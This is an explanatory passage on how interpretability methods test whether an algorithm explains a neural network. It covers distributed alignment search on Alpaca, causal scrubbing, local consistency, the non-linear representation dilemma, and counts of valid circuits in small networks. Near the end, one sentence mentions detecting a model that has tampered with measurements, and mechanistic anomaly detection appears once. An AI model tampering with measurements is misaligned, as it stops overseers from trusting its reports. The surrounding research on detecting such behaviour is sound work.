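1. The researcher chooses a variable of the algorithm, a place in the network to look for it, and a number k of coordinates to represent it.
2. The search starts with an arbitrary rotation R of the activations at that place.
3. It selects a base and a source, and the algorithm supplies the output that should follow from swapping the variable.
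4. The network runs on both inputs. The search applies R to both lists of activations and copies k coordinates from the source's list into the base's.
5. It reverses the rotation, and the network completes its run from there.
6. It compares the output with the algorithm's and adjusts R slightly so that the predicted output becomes more probable. The network's own weights do not change.
7. After many repetitions, the researcher measures the interchange intervention accuracy of the final rotation.

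A rotation loses no information, so only the copied coordinates can alter the output. This is the method's main advantage over a probe, which can find information that the network never uses. However, the search selects coordinates that produce the predicted outputs, so a high score may partly reflect the flexibility of the search. Later work proved that the test becomes trivial if the map can be any function, but rotations are a much narrower class.

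The method also requires researchers to propose an algorithm before they search the network for its variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies this as a "what-then-where" strategy.

### Price judgements in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Earlier studies had tested only small networks trained for particular tasks. The original search had to try different values of k separately, up to 1,024 of them for a list of 1,024 activations. Wu and colleagues made the boundary between copied and uncopied coordinates adjustable, so the search learned k together with the rotation. The boundary starts gradual, with some coordinates partly copied, and becomes sharp during training.

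They asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, and otherwise no. Prices ranged from $0.00 to $9.99, and Alpaca answered about 85% of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Variable to locate | Best accuracy under swaps | Approximate accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
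| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point of the two limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits, as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

All four algorithms answer every question correctly, so Alpaca's ordinary answers could not distinguish them, but swaps can. For example, the base might have limits of $2 and $7 and a price of $1, so the answer is no, while the source has limits of $3 and $8 and a price of $5, so the answer is yes. Copying from the source the fact that the price is above the lower limit should change the base's answer to yes, because $1 is below the base's upper limit of $7. Copying the source's limits instead should leave the answer at no, because $1 is not between $3 and $8.

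The two boundary algorithms beat their random baselines by about 0.40 and 0.36, and the other two by only 0.10 and 0.12. These are the best scores from a search over seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, a range of positions in the text and three training runs, so a typical location would score lower. But all four scores came from the same search, so it does not explain why the boundary algorithms did better. The two boundary algorithms are compatible, since the second adds a variable to the first.

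Wu and colleagues then tested whether the rotations still worked in new conditions. A rotation trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 reached an accuracy of 0.94 with those limits and 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Accuracy was 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

In a control network with random weights, which could not do the task, the search still found rotations with accuracies of up to 0.69, compared with 0.66 for always giving the most common answer. Their accuracy dropped to 0 on all the checks with new conditions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the search had relied on chance structure, and suspected that very large models might be more prone to this. The transfer results are therefore better evidence for the boundary algorithms than the original scores.

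The experiment gave information about Alpaca's steps that its answers alone did not contain, but it did not improve predictions of those answers. Both boundary algorithms always give the right answer, so using one to predict Alpaca's next answer means assuming that Alpaca makes no mistakes. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca answered wrongly, the algorithm with both boundaries still reached 0.71 under swaps. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca used the same mechanism on these questions and narrowly missed the right answer, but the algorithm does not predict which questions Alpaca will get wrong.

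### Accuracy below 100%

According to Wu and colleagues, if accuracy were 100%, researchers could say they had found a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only one. This claim is safest when they have tried every swap, as in the network for comparing shapes. If they have tried only a sample, some of the untested swaps could still fail, even with a perfect score.

A lower score is harder to interpret, because the algorithm may be wrong or the search may have missed the variable. Failing to find a structure therefore does not prove that it is absent. Wu and colleagues warn that a rotation can miss variables that the network represents in a highly non-linear way, and that researchers can test only the algorithms they think of.

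The network's own mistakes also lower the score if the algorithm describes the ideal solution. The score can still be higher than the network's accuracy, as the left-boundary score of 0.90 shows, because a swap can occasionally put the network in a better state than its own. An algorithm that reproduced the mistakes could score 100% even for an unreliable network.

An average can also hide which inputs the algorithm describes. Suppose an algorithm for adding three numbers from 1 to 10 scores 0.81. It might describe the network accurately on 900 of the 1,000 possible inputs, with swaps between any two of those always succeeding and swaps involving any of the other 100 always failing (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Or about one swap in five might fail for every input, in which case the algorithm is not fully accurate on any of them.

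A score below 100% can therefore help to compare algorithms, if the same search was used for each and the scores account for chance. It does not justify using an algorithm to explain a particular output, because that output may be one of the exceptions.

### Combining partial algorithms

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried to separate the inputs on which an algorithm describes a network from those on which it does not. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then looked for seven possible variables at each layer: each of the three numbers, the three sums of two numbers, and the total. The results were stable whether they used 64, 128 or 256 coordinates.

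With 256 coordinates, the search could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4. By layer 11 it could locate only the total. The change between these layers was gradual, and no variable except the total had perfect accuracy. Among the sums of two numbers, X + Y scored best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its computation at Y cannot use Z.

The total scored perfectly at every layer, even those where the network had not yet added anything. The 256 coordinates could carry everything about the input that affected the answer, and copying all of that information also copies the total. The algorithm with the total as its only variable matches the network perfectly but is still a black box, so Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial.

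Pîslar and colleagues' solution was a combined model that applies different algorithms to different inputs. For example, it might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and use the trivial algorithm for larger values. They measured the strength of a combined model by the share of inputs for which it uses a nontrivial algorithm.

To form the groups, they tested swaps between every pair of inputs, in both directions. For each algorithm, they started with the inputs that had the most successful swaps and added others as long as the group's average accuracy stayed above a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest group to its algorithm and repeated the procedure with the remaining inputs. In an example with eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4, one algorithm's group had five inputs and an average accuracy of 0.45. A second algorithm had no successful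 swaps among the other three, so the combined model had a strength of 62%.

In the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues applied this to layer 7, where the single algorithms were only partly accurate. Combined models covered more inputs than single ones at thresholds between 0.9 and 1, but the advantage disappeared at 0.8. They repeated the experiment with logical expressions that join two truth values with "and" or "or" and may negate either value or the whole expression. There are 64 such expressions. At layer 10 the results were:

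| Required accuracy | Inputs covered by single algorithms | Inputs covered by combined models |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% or less | 75% in one combination, 88% in another |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

The table shows a trade-off between how many inputs an explanation covers and how faithful it is. A single algorithm can cover every expression if the researcher accepts one failed swap in five. Accepting no failures means leaving some expressions unexplained, though combining algorithms leaves fewer of them.

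Accuracy is perfect at the strictest threshold partly because Pîslar and colleagues chose the inputs in each group based on the success of their swaps. The score also covers only swaps within a group. The procedure returns lists of inputs but no general rule for which algorithm the network will use, so it could not classify an expression outside the 64. But the lists contain information that is missing from a single average of 0.8, and a researcher could search them for such a rule.

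### A common language for other methods

Geiger and colleagues claim that causal abstraction provides a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. They express many existing methods in its terms, including activation patching, circuit analysis, causal scrubbing, probes and steering, which changes a network's behaviour by altering its activations. They also count abstract interpretation, which one of Jenner's readers recommended, as a special case.

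The translations differ mainly in the simple model that each method compares with the network:

| Method | Simple model |
|---|---|
| LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one input | An input linked directly to an output |
| Causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through a component | An input, an intermediate variable and an output |
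| Removing components, including circuit analysis | An input, an output and a switch that records whether the components are missing |
| Distributed alignment search | Any algorithm the researcher proposes |

These models contain very different amounts of information. The model for LIME has no intermediate steps, so it would be the same for Networks A and B on numbers from 0 to 10. The switch shows whether a behaviour survives the removal of some components, but not what the remaining ones compute. Similarly, Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can steer a network through a variable if swaps reveal how the network uses it, but can also steer a network without learning how it normally works. Steering may put activations into states that no input produces.

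Some methods fit the theory only approximately. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rewrite a list of activations as a longer list of mostly zeros, then reconstruct the original from it. An exact translation requires perfect reconstruction, which they do not achieve in practice.

A shared vocabulary makes it easier to see what each method tests, but it does not make the methods' results equivalent. Causal scrubbing also begins with a proposed algorithm, but uses it only to decide which inputs can supply replacement activations. Nobody intervenes on the algorithm itself, so Geiger and colleagues represent causal scrubbing with the same three-variable model they use for circuit analysis.

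## Three tests of an explanation that accept different hypotheses

Testing an explanation of a network requires choosing which activations to replace and what to compare afterwards. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, examined three tests that differ on both points. The first is the interchange intervention test of Geiger and colleagues. The second is causal scrubbing, described in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The third checks for "locally consistent abstractions", which apply the condition in Jenner's agenda to one node of a network at a time.

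In the comparison, every test uses the same form of hypothesis, which consists of a small computational graph and a matching that pairs each of its nodes with a different node of the network. Any connection in the graph must also exist in the network. The hypothesis implies that unmatched network nodes are unimportant.

| Test | What it replaces | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange interventions | Any matched activations, with their values on other inputs | The network's output and the hypothesis's output after the same swap |
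| Causal scrubbing | Every activation for which the hypothesis permits a substitute | The network's average performance before and after |
| Local consistency | Nothing, or only the values that feed into one node | Each node's simplified value and the value that the hypothesis computes for it |

### Causal scrubbing and the unfolded network

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should be harmless if the hypothesis is right. Suppose a network receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, node A checks whether the first exceeds 3, node B checks whether the second does, and node C is unimportant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the test can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. It can replace C's activation with its activation on any input.

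Redwood Research preferred to replace activations with those from other inputs rather than with zeros or averages, which the network may never produce. An activation from a random input is a typical value for its node but carries no information about the current input.

The test begins at the output and works backwards. For each matched node that feeds into the current one, it picks a random input on which the hypothesis gives that node the same value as before. It then uses the new input to repeat the procedure for the nodes further back. Unmatched nodes that feed into the same node share one random input.

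Each path through the network can therefore end at a different input, as if someone had unfolded the network into a tree. For example, take a network with input x and these nodes:

- p = 2x
- q = x + p
- output = p + q

When x is 1, p is 2, q is 3 and the output is 5. Three paths lead from x to the output: through p alone, through p and then q, and through q alone. The tree has a separate copy of x for each path and two copies of p. If the copies of x are 1, 2 and 3 in that order, the first copy of p is 2 and the second is 4. Then q is 3 + 4 = 7 and the output is 2 + 7 = 9. Swapping in values of p and q from other inputs can never mix three inputs in this way in the original network, because the output depends only on p and q.

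Jenner and colleagues therefore expected causal scrubbing to reject some hypotheses that pass the other tests. But the running time of causal scrubbing can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, whereas a single trial of either other test takes linear time.

Redwood Research reported scores on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance after shuffling the correct answers. One experiment used a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. A hypothesis about which three attention heads matter and how two of them work scored 88%. The score was 84% when the hypothesis instead described how the third head works, and 72% when it described how all three work. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more ways to fail.

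The other experiment concerned induction, in which a model predicts that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text. A simple hypothesis recovered only 35%. Revising it, mostly by letting information flow along extra paths, raised this to 86%. Part of that gain may come from making fewer replacements, since every path treated as important restricts what the test can swap.

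### Why local consistency checks one step at a time

The other two tests look only at outputs, so they never have to translate an intermediate activation. Local consistency compares intermediate values and needs an abstraction map τ for every matched node. Researchers can learn these maps, and they accept a hypothesis if any suitable maps exist. At the output, τ must leave the value unchanged, since otherwise a map that sent every output to the same value would make the test trivial. For each node X of the hypothesis, the condition is

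hypothesis's step for X(τ(values feeding in)) = τ(network's step for X(values feeding in))

When an experimenter gives a node activations taken from two different inputs, the node may compute a value that no input produces. The other tests pass this value on through the network, so a hypothesis can fail because of behaviour that never occurs in ordinary runs. Local consistency checks only one step, so it simplifies the value and compares it without passing it to later nodes.

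Local consistency also keeps errors from accumulating. Suppose a network doubles a number 20 times, and the hypothesis introduces an error of 0.001 at each step. The local errors add up to 0.02, but the final answer is off by about 1,049. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a simulated double pendulum, a chaotic system, where the hypothesis is the same simulation with less precise numbers. The hypothesis has only a small error under local consistency, but it is completely wrong under the other tests if the simulation runs long enough. The small error better reflects how well the hypothesis describes the mechanism, but the large one matters to anybody who wants to predict where the pendulum will be.

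If the local condition holds exactly for all possible values, the whole hypothesis is also consistent. But the tests can accept different hypotheses when researchers check only certain inputs or allow approximate agreement.

### One network and one hypothesis

Network C receives two bits, a and b, and adds them twice:

- s₁ = a + b
- s₂ = a + b
- output = (s₁ + s₂)/2

The hypothesis is that s₁ adds the bits and the output copies s₁. The hypothesis has no node for s₂, so it treats s₂ as unimportant. The four inputs are equally likely, and their bits sum to 0, 1, 1 and 2.

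An interchange intervention with (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source changes s₁ from 0 to 2. The hypothesis predicts an output of 2, but the network outputs (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The prediction and the output agree only when the base and source have the same sum, which is true of 6 of the 16 possible pairs. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 0.375, and the hypothesis fails.

On the input (0, 1), the output is 1. Causal scrubbing can take s₁ from (1, 0), which has the same sum, so s₁ remains 1. It can take s₂ from any input, such as (1, 1), which makes s₂ equal to 2 and the output 1.5. Over all permitted replacements, the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.25. Shuffled answers would give an error of 1, so the hypothesis recovers 75% of the performance and again falls short. However, the average output is still 1, so a researcher who measured the average output instead of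 the error would see no change and accept the hypothesis.

For local consistency, the maps can leave every value unchanged. On all four inputs, s₁ equals a + b and the output equals s₁, so the hypothesis passes. This result depends on taking all activations from the same input. Jenner and colleagues also describe a version that takes each value feeding into a node from a separate input. With s₁ from (0, 0) and s₂ from (1, 1), the output is 1 but the hypothesis predicts 0, so that version rejects it.

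The rejections are right for anyone who plans to edit s₁, because the hypothesis wrongly predicts the effect of the edit. They are less clearly right for someone who only wants to explain the network's ordinary outputs, since the hypothesis predicts each of these correctly and describes an addition that the network does perform. Jenner did not find it obvious that a second copy of a mechanism is "important for the output" when nobody intends to intervene.

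### Other hypotheses that divide the tests

The comparison includes several more disagreements. Here "local consistency" means the version that uses one input at a time.

| Hypothesis | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an invented mechanism that has no effect on the output | Accept | Accepts | Rejects |
| Treats a node as constant because it never varies on the chosen inputs | Sometimes reject | Sometimes rejects | Accepts |
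| Passes the entire input along from node to node | Reject | Accepts | Rejects |

An extreme case of an invented mechanism involves a network whose output is always 0. Its first node computes a + b for two bits, but the hypothesis is that it computes a − b. No replacement changes the output, so the hypothesis passes both tests that depend only on outputs. It fails the local consistency test because the node has the value 1 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no map can turn the same value into both 1 and −1. Rejection is the better verdict, since the hypothesis is wrong about what the node computes. An interchange intervention accuracy of 100% therefore does not guarantee a valid causal abstraction when the hypothesis has several intermediate variables. Jenner and colleagues thought that a preference for simple hypotheses might exclude such inventions, but did not know whether it would exclude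 them all.

Network A, which computes the distance between x and y, illustrates the constant node. If x is larger than y on every chosen input, h₂ is always 0, and a hypothesis can treat it as fixed. Local consistency accepts this hypothesis. An interchange intervention that takes x from (7, 4) and y from (9, 8) makes h₂ equal to 1, so the hypothesis is rejected. The rejection is a useful warning if the goal is to know how the network behaves on new inputs. But accepting the hypothesis is better for mechanistic anomaly detection, because the network's output on (2, 6) disagrees with it, and that disagreement should flag the input as anomalous. A stricter test could force researchers to include the workings of h₂ in the hypothesis, and then (2, 6) would look normal.

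Causal scrubbing accepts the hypothesis that passes everything along, because under that hypothesis two inputs are equivalent only if they are identical, so no replacements are allowed. The other tests reject it because its output, which is just the original input, differs from the network's answer. Rejection again seems right, because the hypothesis does not describe how the network reaches its answer.

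Another weakness of early versions of the interchange test was that they replaced only one variable at a time. Jenner and colleagues constructed a network with five identical nodes that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the network outputs the majority verdict. In the false hypothesis, two nodes check only that the number is at least 5, two check only that it is at most 10, and one checks both. The output is "true" if at least four nodes return "true". No single swap reveals the difference between the network and the hypothesis. Causal scrubbing does, because the share of "true" outputs on the inputs 1, 7 and 18 falls from 1/3 to 11/48. Later versions of the interchange test allow several swaps at once and also reject the hypothesis.

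A hypothesis that passes exact causal abstraction, which checks every variable after every intervention, also passes the interchange and local tests. Jenner and colleagues believed that none of the other tests implied another, though they had not written out a counterexample for every pair. Researchers could require a hypothesis to pass all three, but Jenner doubted that this was desirable. Stricter tests make explanations harder to find and often larger, and nobody knew how much they improve predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

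A reader who had worked with causal scrubbing thought the comparison left out an important advantage of the method. Causal scrubbing specifies which replacements to make, as well as how to make them, so that each node of the hypothesis still receives its usual combinations of values with their usual frequencies. Interchange intervention accuracy, by contrast, depends on how often the researcher tries each swap. The reader also thought the tree was a way to state more precise hypotheses, not a source of strictness. For instance, a hypothesis can state that one head matters only through its effect on another.

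This makes results easier to compare, since two researchers with the same hypothesis will run the same test if they agree on how to write the network as a graph. The reader said that causal scrubbing encourages rewriting the graph to suit the hypothesis. One of the comparison's authors replied that a hypothesis no longer makes a precise claim about the original computation if any rewriting with the same outputs is allowed.

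### Causal scrubbing on graphs with known answers

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) tested the method on small handwritten computations, for which the correct explanation was known in advance. One computation added four digits in the order ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. The paper compared 24 hypotheses, one for each order of the digits. The correct hypothesis had an error of 0, and shuffled answers had an error of 68.2. Exchanging x₀ and x₁ made no difference, as it should. For other changes, the error grew with the number of intermediate sums that the hypothesis got wrong.

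Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish different ways of computing the same function inside a single node. Scheurer and colleagues built a graph that checks whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁ and tested the hypothesis that it checks whether x₀ > x₁. The two checks are equivalent for the positive numbers they used, and the error was 0. A developer of causal scrubbing pointed out that this limitation applies only within a node. If a hypothesis divides a sorting algorithm into its steps, the method can tell quicksort from mergesort.

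A more serious failure occurred when the network itself made mistakes. In one example, the correct answer was 1 if exactly one of two bits was 1, but the network always returned the first bit. The false hypothesis was that it returned the second. Causal scrubbing therefore kept the second bit and replaced the first at random:

| Input | Correct answer | Network's answer | Original error | Average error after scrubbing |
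|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 in both cases, so the hypothesis appears to explain all the performance. Random answers would also score 0.5 here, but Scheurer and colleagues found the same effect in a network that did better than chance. The network added a list of numbers, the last of which was 1 or −1, and always gave an answer that was 2 too high. The false hypothesis left out the last number. Scrubbing reduced the error to 0 in a quarter of cases, raised it to 4 in another quarter and left it at 2 in the rest, so the average remained 2.

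Scheurer and colleagues recommended looking at the error on each input, which would expose both mistakes. Another suggestion was to search for the permitted replacements that do the most damage. If these can be chosen separately for each input, the error in the two-bit example rises to 1 on all four inputs.

One commenter defended averages, arguing that some of a network's errors are noise and that an explanation of its overall performance need not reproduce them. Another replied that if a supposedly irrelevant activation affects the outputs, the hypothesis is wrong, and the omitted part might matter on other inputs. The examples support checking individual inputs, at least when the aim is to explain a particular output. They do not show how often such cancellation happens in trained networks, and Scheurer and colleagues made no claim about this.

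### Comparisons of faithfulness tests since 2023

Later work has mostly compared ways of replacing activations, and the choice still affects whether an explanation passes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits that pass a test that replaces activations with their averages but are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing. In early results, one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was by itself much harder to satisfy than the test with averages.

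Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness scores identify the better of two circuits of equal size. They used four automatic methods to find circuits in language models. The score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full network's. As a separate check, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the network on new prompts or, in a task about completing a span of years, how often its end year was later than the start year. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the circuit with the better score did worse on the check in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

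Some disagreement is expected, because similar probabilities and identical answers are different goals. The check also used activations from other prompts, so it was not a neutral standard. Changing only the replacements is more informative. For the task about years, Geng and colleagues made variants of a known circuit and kept the variants and the check fixed. The worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements were activations from other prompts, but in 53.4% when they were zeros. Among the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit gave a valid end year less often than the other circuit, by about 26 percentage points on average.

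These experiments do not settle the 2023 disagreement, because they rank circuits and do not run the three tests on the same hypotheses. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) comes closer to local consistency, with a measure that requires an explanation to agree with the system at each step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still lists both causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as popular approaches.

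Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing at Redwood Research, came to doubt that the choice of test mattered much. Shlegeris still considered causal scrubbing's measure the most reasonable available, but thought no one had produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy models. The explanations' poor scores helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris recommended judging methods that use a network's internals by their results on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with measurements.

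## Whether any network can be matched to any algorithm

An algorithm passes the interchange intervention test if some abstraction map makes the swaps succeed, so the result depends on which maps researchers allow. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not restrict the maps in this way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the maps are unrestricted, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that performs the task. A perfect score would then give no evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

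### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns abstraction maps that first apply a reversible function to turn a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates, then read each variable of the algorithm from its own set of those coordinates. Swaps work as in distributed alignment search, with the reversible function in place of the rotation.

A rotation is one reversible function among many. If researchers may use any of them, there is always a map under which every swap agrees with the algorithm, provided that five assumptions hold:

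- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer, whether or not any input produces those activations.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
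- The network answers every input correctly.

Network A fails the second assumption because the inputs (7, 4) and (9, 6) both give first-layer activations of 3 and 0. But Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy it, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in language models that cannot produce some tokens in their vocabulary, though this seems rare in practice.

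### A map that works as a lookup table

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its middle layer has two activations. The first is 1 if the answer is 1 and −1 if the answer is 0, and the second is a copy of a. The last step outputs 1 if the first activation is positive and 0 otherwise.

The proposed algorithm takes a different route:

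- V = a AND b
- output = (a OR b) AND NOT V

No neuron in the network holds V. To construct a map anyway, we number the inputs from 1 to 4 and rewrite the activations for each input as its number, written twice:

| Input | Activations | V | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 2, 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 3, 3 |
| 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1 | 4, 4 |

The first coordinate represents V, which is 1 if the coordinate is 4 and 0 otherwise. The second coordinate is spare. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying the first coordinate gives (4, 2). According to the algorithm, V is now 1 and the output should be 0. No input produces the coordinates (4, 2), so we can map them back to any unused pair of activations that leads to 0, such as (−5, 0).

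The algorithm determines the required output for every combination of base and source:

| Base | Source 0, 0 | Source 0, 1 | Source 1, 0 | Source 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four of these 16 swaps use the same input twice, so they leave the activations unchanged and give the right output because the network solves the task. For each of the other 12, we choose a different unused pair of activations that leads to the required output. The interchange intervention accuracy is then 100%.

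The general proof uses the same construction. There are always unused activations, because the inputs can be listed one by one while activations can take any value on a continuous scale. If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof builds the map one layer at a time.

The map in this example contains the algorithm's answer to every swap, so the computation that the test attributes to the network comes from the map. Jenner's abstraction map that finishes the computation by itself has a similar defect.

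A linear map, such as a rotation, cannot pass all 16 swaps. The activations for (0, 0) and (0, 1) differ by (−2, 0), and so do those for (1, 1) and (1, 0). Under a linear map, copying V from (0, 0) into (0, 1) therefore changes the activations by the same amount as copying V from (1, 1) into (1, 0). The base inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 0), both have a first activation of 1, so the network must give the same output after either swap. But the algorithm outputs 1 when the source is (0, 0) and 0 when it is (1, 1).

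### Experiments with learned maps

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from examples. Sutter and colleagues tried to learn three kinds of map and scored them on new swaps. Identity maps leave the activations unchanged and assign whole neurons to each variable. Linear maps rotate the activations. Non-linear maps are reversible neural networks.

One task was a version of Geiger and colleagues' comparison of two pairs of shapes, with lists of numbers instead of shapes. Small three-layer networks learned to answer more than 99% of questions correctly. The scores depended on both the algorithm and the kind of map:

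| Algorithm | Identity map | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares one or both pairs as a separate step | Usually the lowest | Much lower in the third layer than before | Nearly 100% in every layer |
| Copies the first list, then does everything else in one step | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |

A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network has merged the comparisons by the third layer. The non-linear maps remove this difference between layers, and the most complex of them also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

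The algorithm that copies the first list is an exception, since the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist for it too. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on 1,280,000 swaps, it fitted no more than 55% of them. When they trained it on only 1,000, it fitted more than 99%. The map could apparently memorise a small set of swaps but not a large one, so its limited size already restricted which algorithms could pass.

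Another experiment used networks with a known algorithm. The task was to compare three pairs of lists and output "true" if the second pair matched and at least one of the others did too. One algorithm, And-Or, first checks whether either of the other pairs matches, then combines the result with the second pair. The other, And-Or-And, checks the first and second pairs together and the second and third pairs together, then asks whether either check succeeded. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use And-Or and others to use And-Or-And, then tested each network for both algorithms. The results at the second layer, where they had placed the variables, were:

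| Algorithm the network learned | Its score with a linear map | Other algorithm's score with a linear map | Scores with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | About 100% | About 75% | Almost the same for both |
| And-Or | About 100% | About 65% | About 100% for both |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, while the non-linear maps could not distinguish the two. This is stronger evidence than the drop in the third layer, where nobody knew the correct answer.

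Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, one sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and a later one describes Kristi giving something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm records in one variable whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name.

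With non-linear maps, the algorithm reached 100% on randomly weighted models of every size, although these models could not do the task. After training, only the two larger models could do it. The two smaller ones still matched the algorithm, but less closely than with random weights. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only in the fully trained model.

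Models with random weights violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so a perfect match is impossible for them. If the base and the source are the same text, the map and its reverse cancel out and the model gives its usual answer, which is often wrong. But most trials use two different texts, and the map can put the model into a state that leads to the right name. Comparing the score with the model's ordinary accuracy would reveal this problem.

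Another check is to use separate sets of names in the training and test sentences, which could share names in the main experiment. With this change, the non-linear map failed on the largest model with random weights but remained perfect on the trained model. The linear map also did reasonably well on the trained model.

### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

A network can also have many explanations when the maps are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, the same function as in the lookup-table example.

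In one of their two searches, they listed every circuit that gave the right answers by itself, then every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logic gates. The same neuron can fit more than one gate. For example, a neuron that computes a + b has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It represents OR if only 0 counts as "false", and AND if both 0 and 1 do. Whether an interpretation is consistent depends on the gates that follow.

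In the other search, they began with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could represent its variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 56 algorithms for XOR that could fit into a network of this depth, but tested only two in this example, both of which passed.

| Explanations of the XOR network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that always give the right answer | 85 |
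| Interpretations of these circuits as logic gates | 45,543 |
| Ways to place the two algorithms in the network | 159 |

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on other networks and logical functions. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true numbers of interpretations are higher, because the search skipped the largest circuits and any gate that spans several neurons.

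These numbers overstate the disagreement in one respect, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A network may compute a value twice, as Network C does, and then both placements can be correct. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between two models under all corresponding interventions does not determine where the detailed model represents each variable. Two different algorithms that both score 100% on the same network are harder to reconcile.

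Several explanations can also pass easily on tiny logical tasks, because two bits have only four combinations. When a network had to compute more functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but it stopped falling beyond about four functions. The problem remained in a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to distinguish images of the digits 0 and 1. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each would be part of a valid circuit for the whole network if the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, but those layers were too large to search. Nobody has made a similar count for a language model.

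### The argument that a rock can run a program

Philosophers have a similar worry about physical systems in general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) relates the theorem to arguments by Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992). Putnam and Searle criticized a simple account of computation, on which a physical system runs a program if we can match its successive states to those of the program. This account is too permissive, because even a rock warming in the sun would count as adding 7, 4 and 6. The rock passes through a series of slightly different states, and we could label them with the states of a program that adds these numbers.

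The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a stricter account, in which a system implements a program only if it has separate parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state. These parts must affect one another as the program specifies, including in states that did not occur but could have. The labelled rock fails because its labels cover only one run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to adding up a different list.

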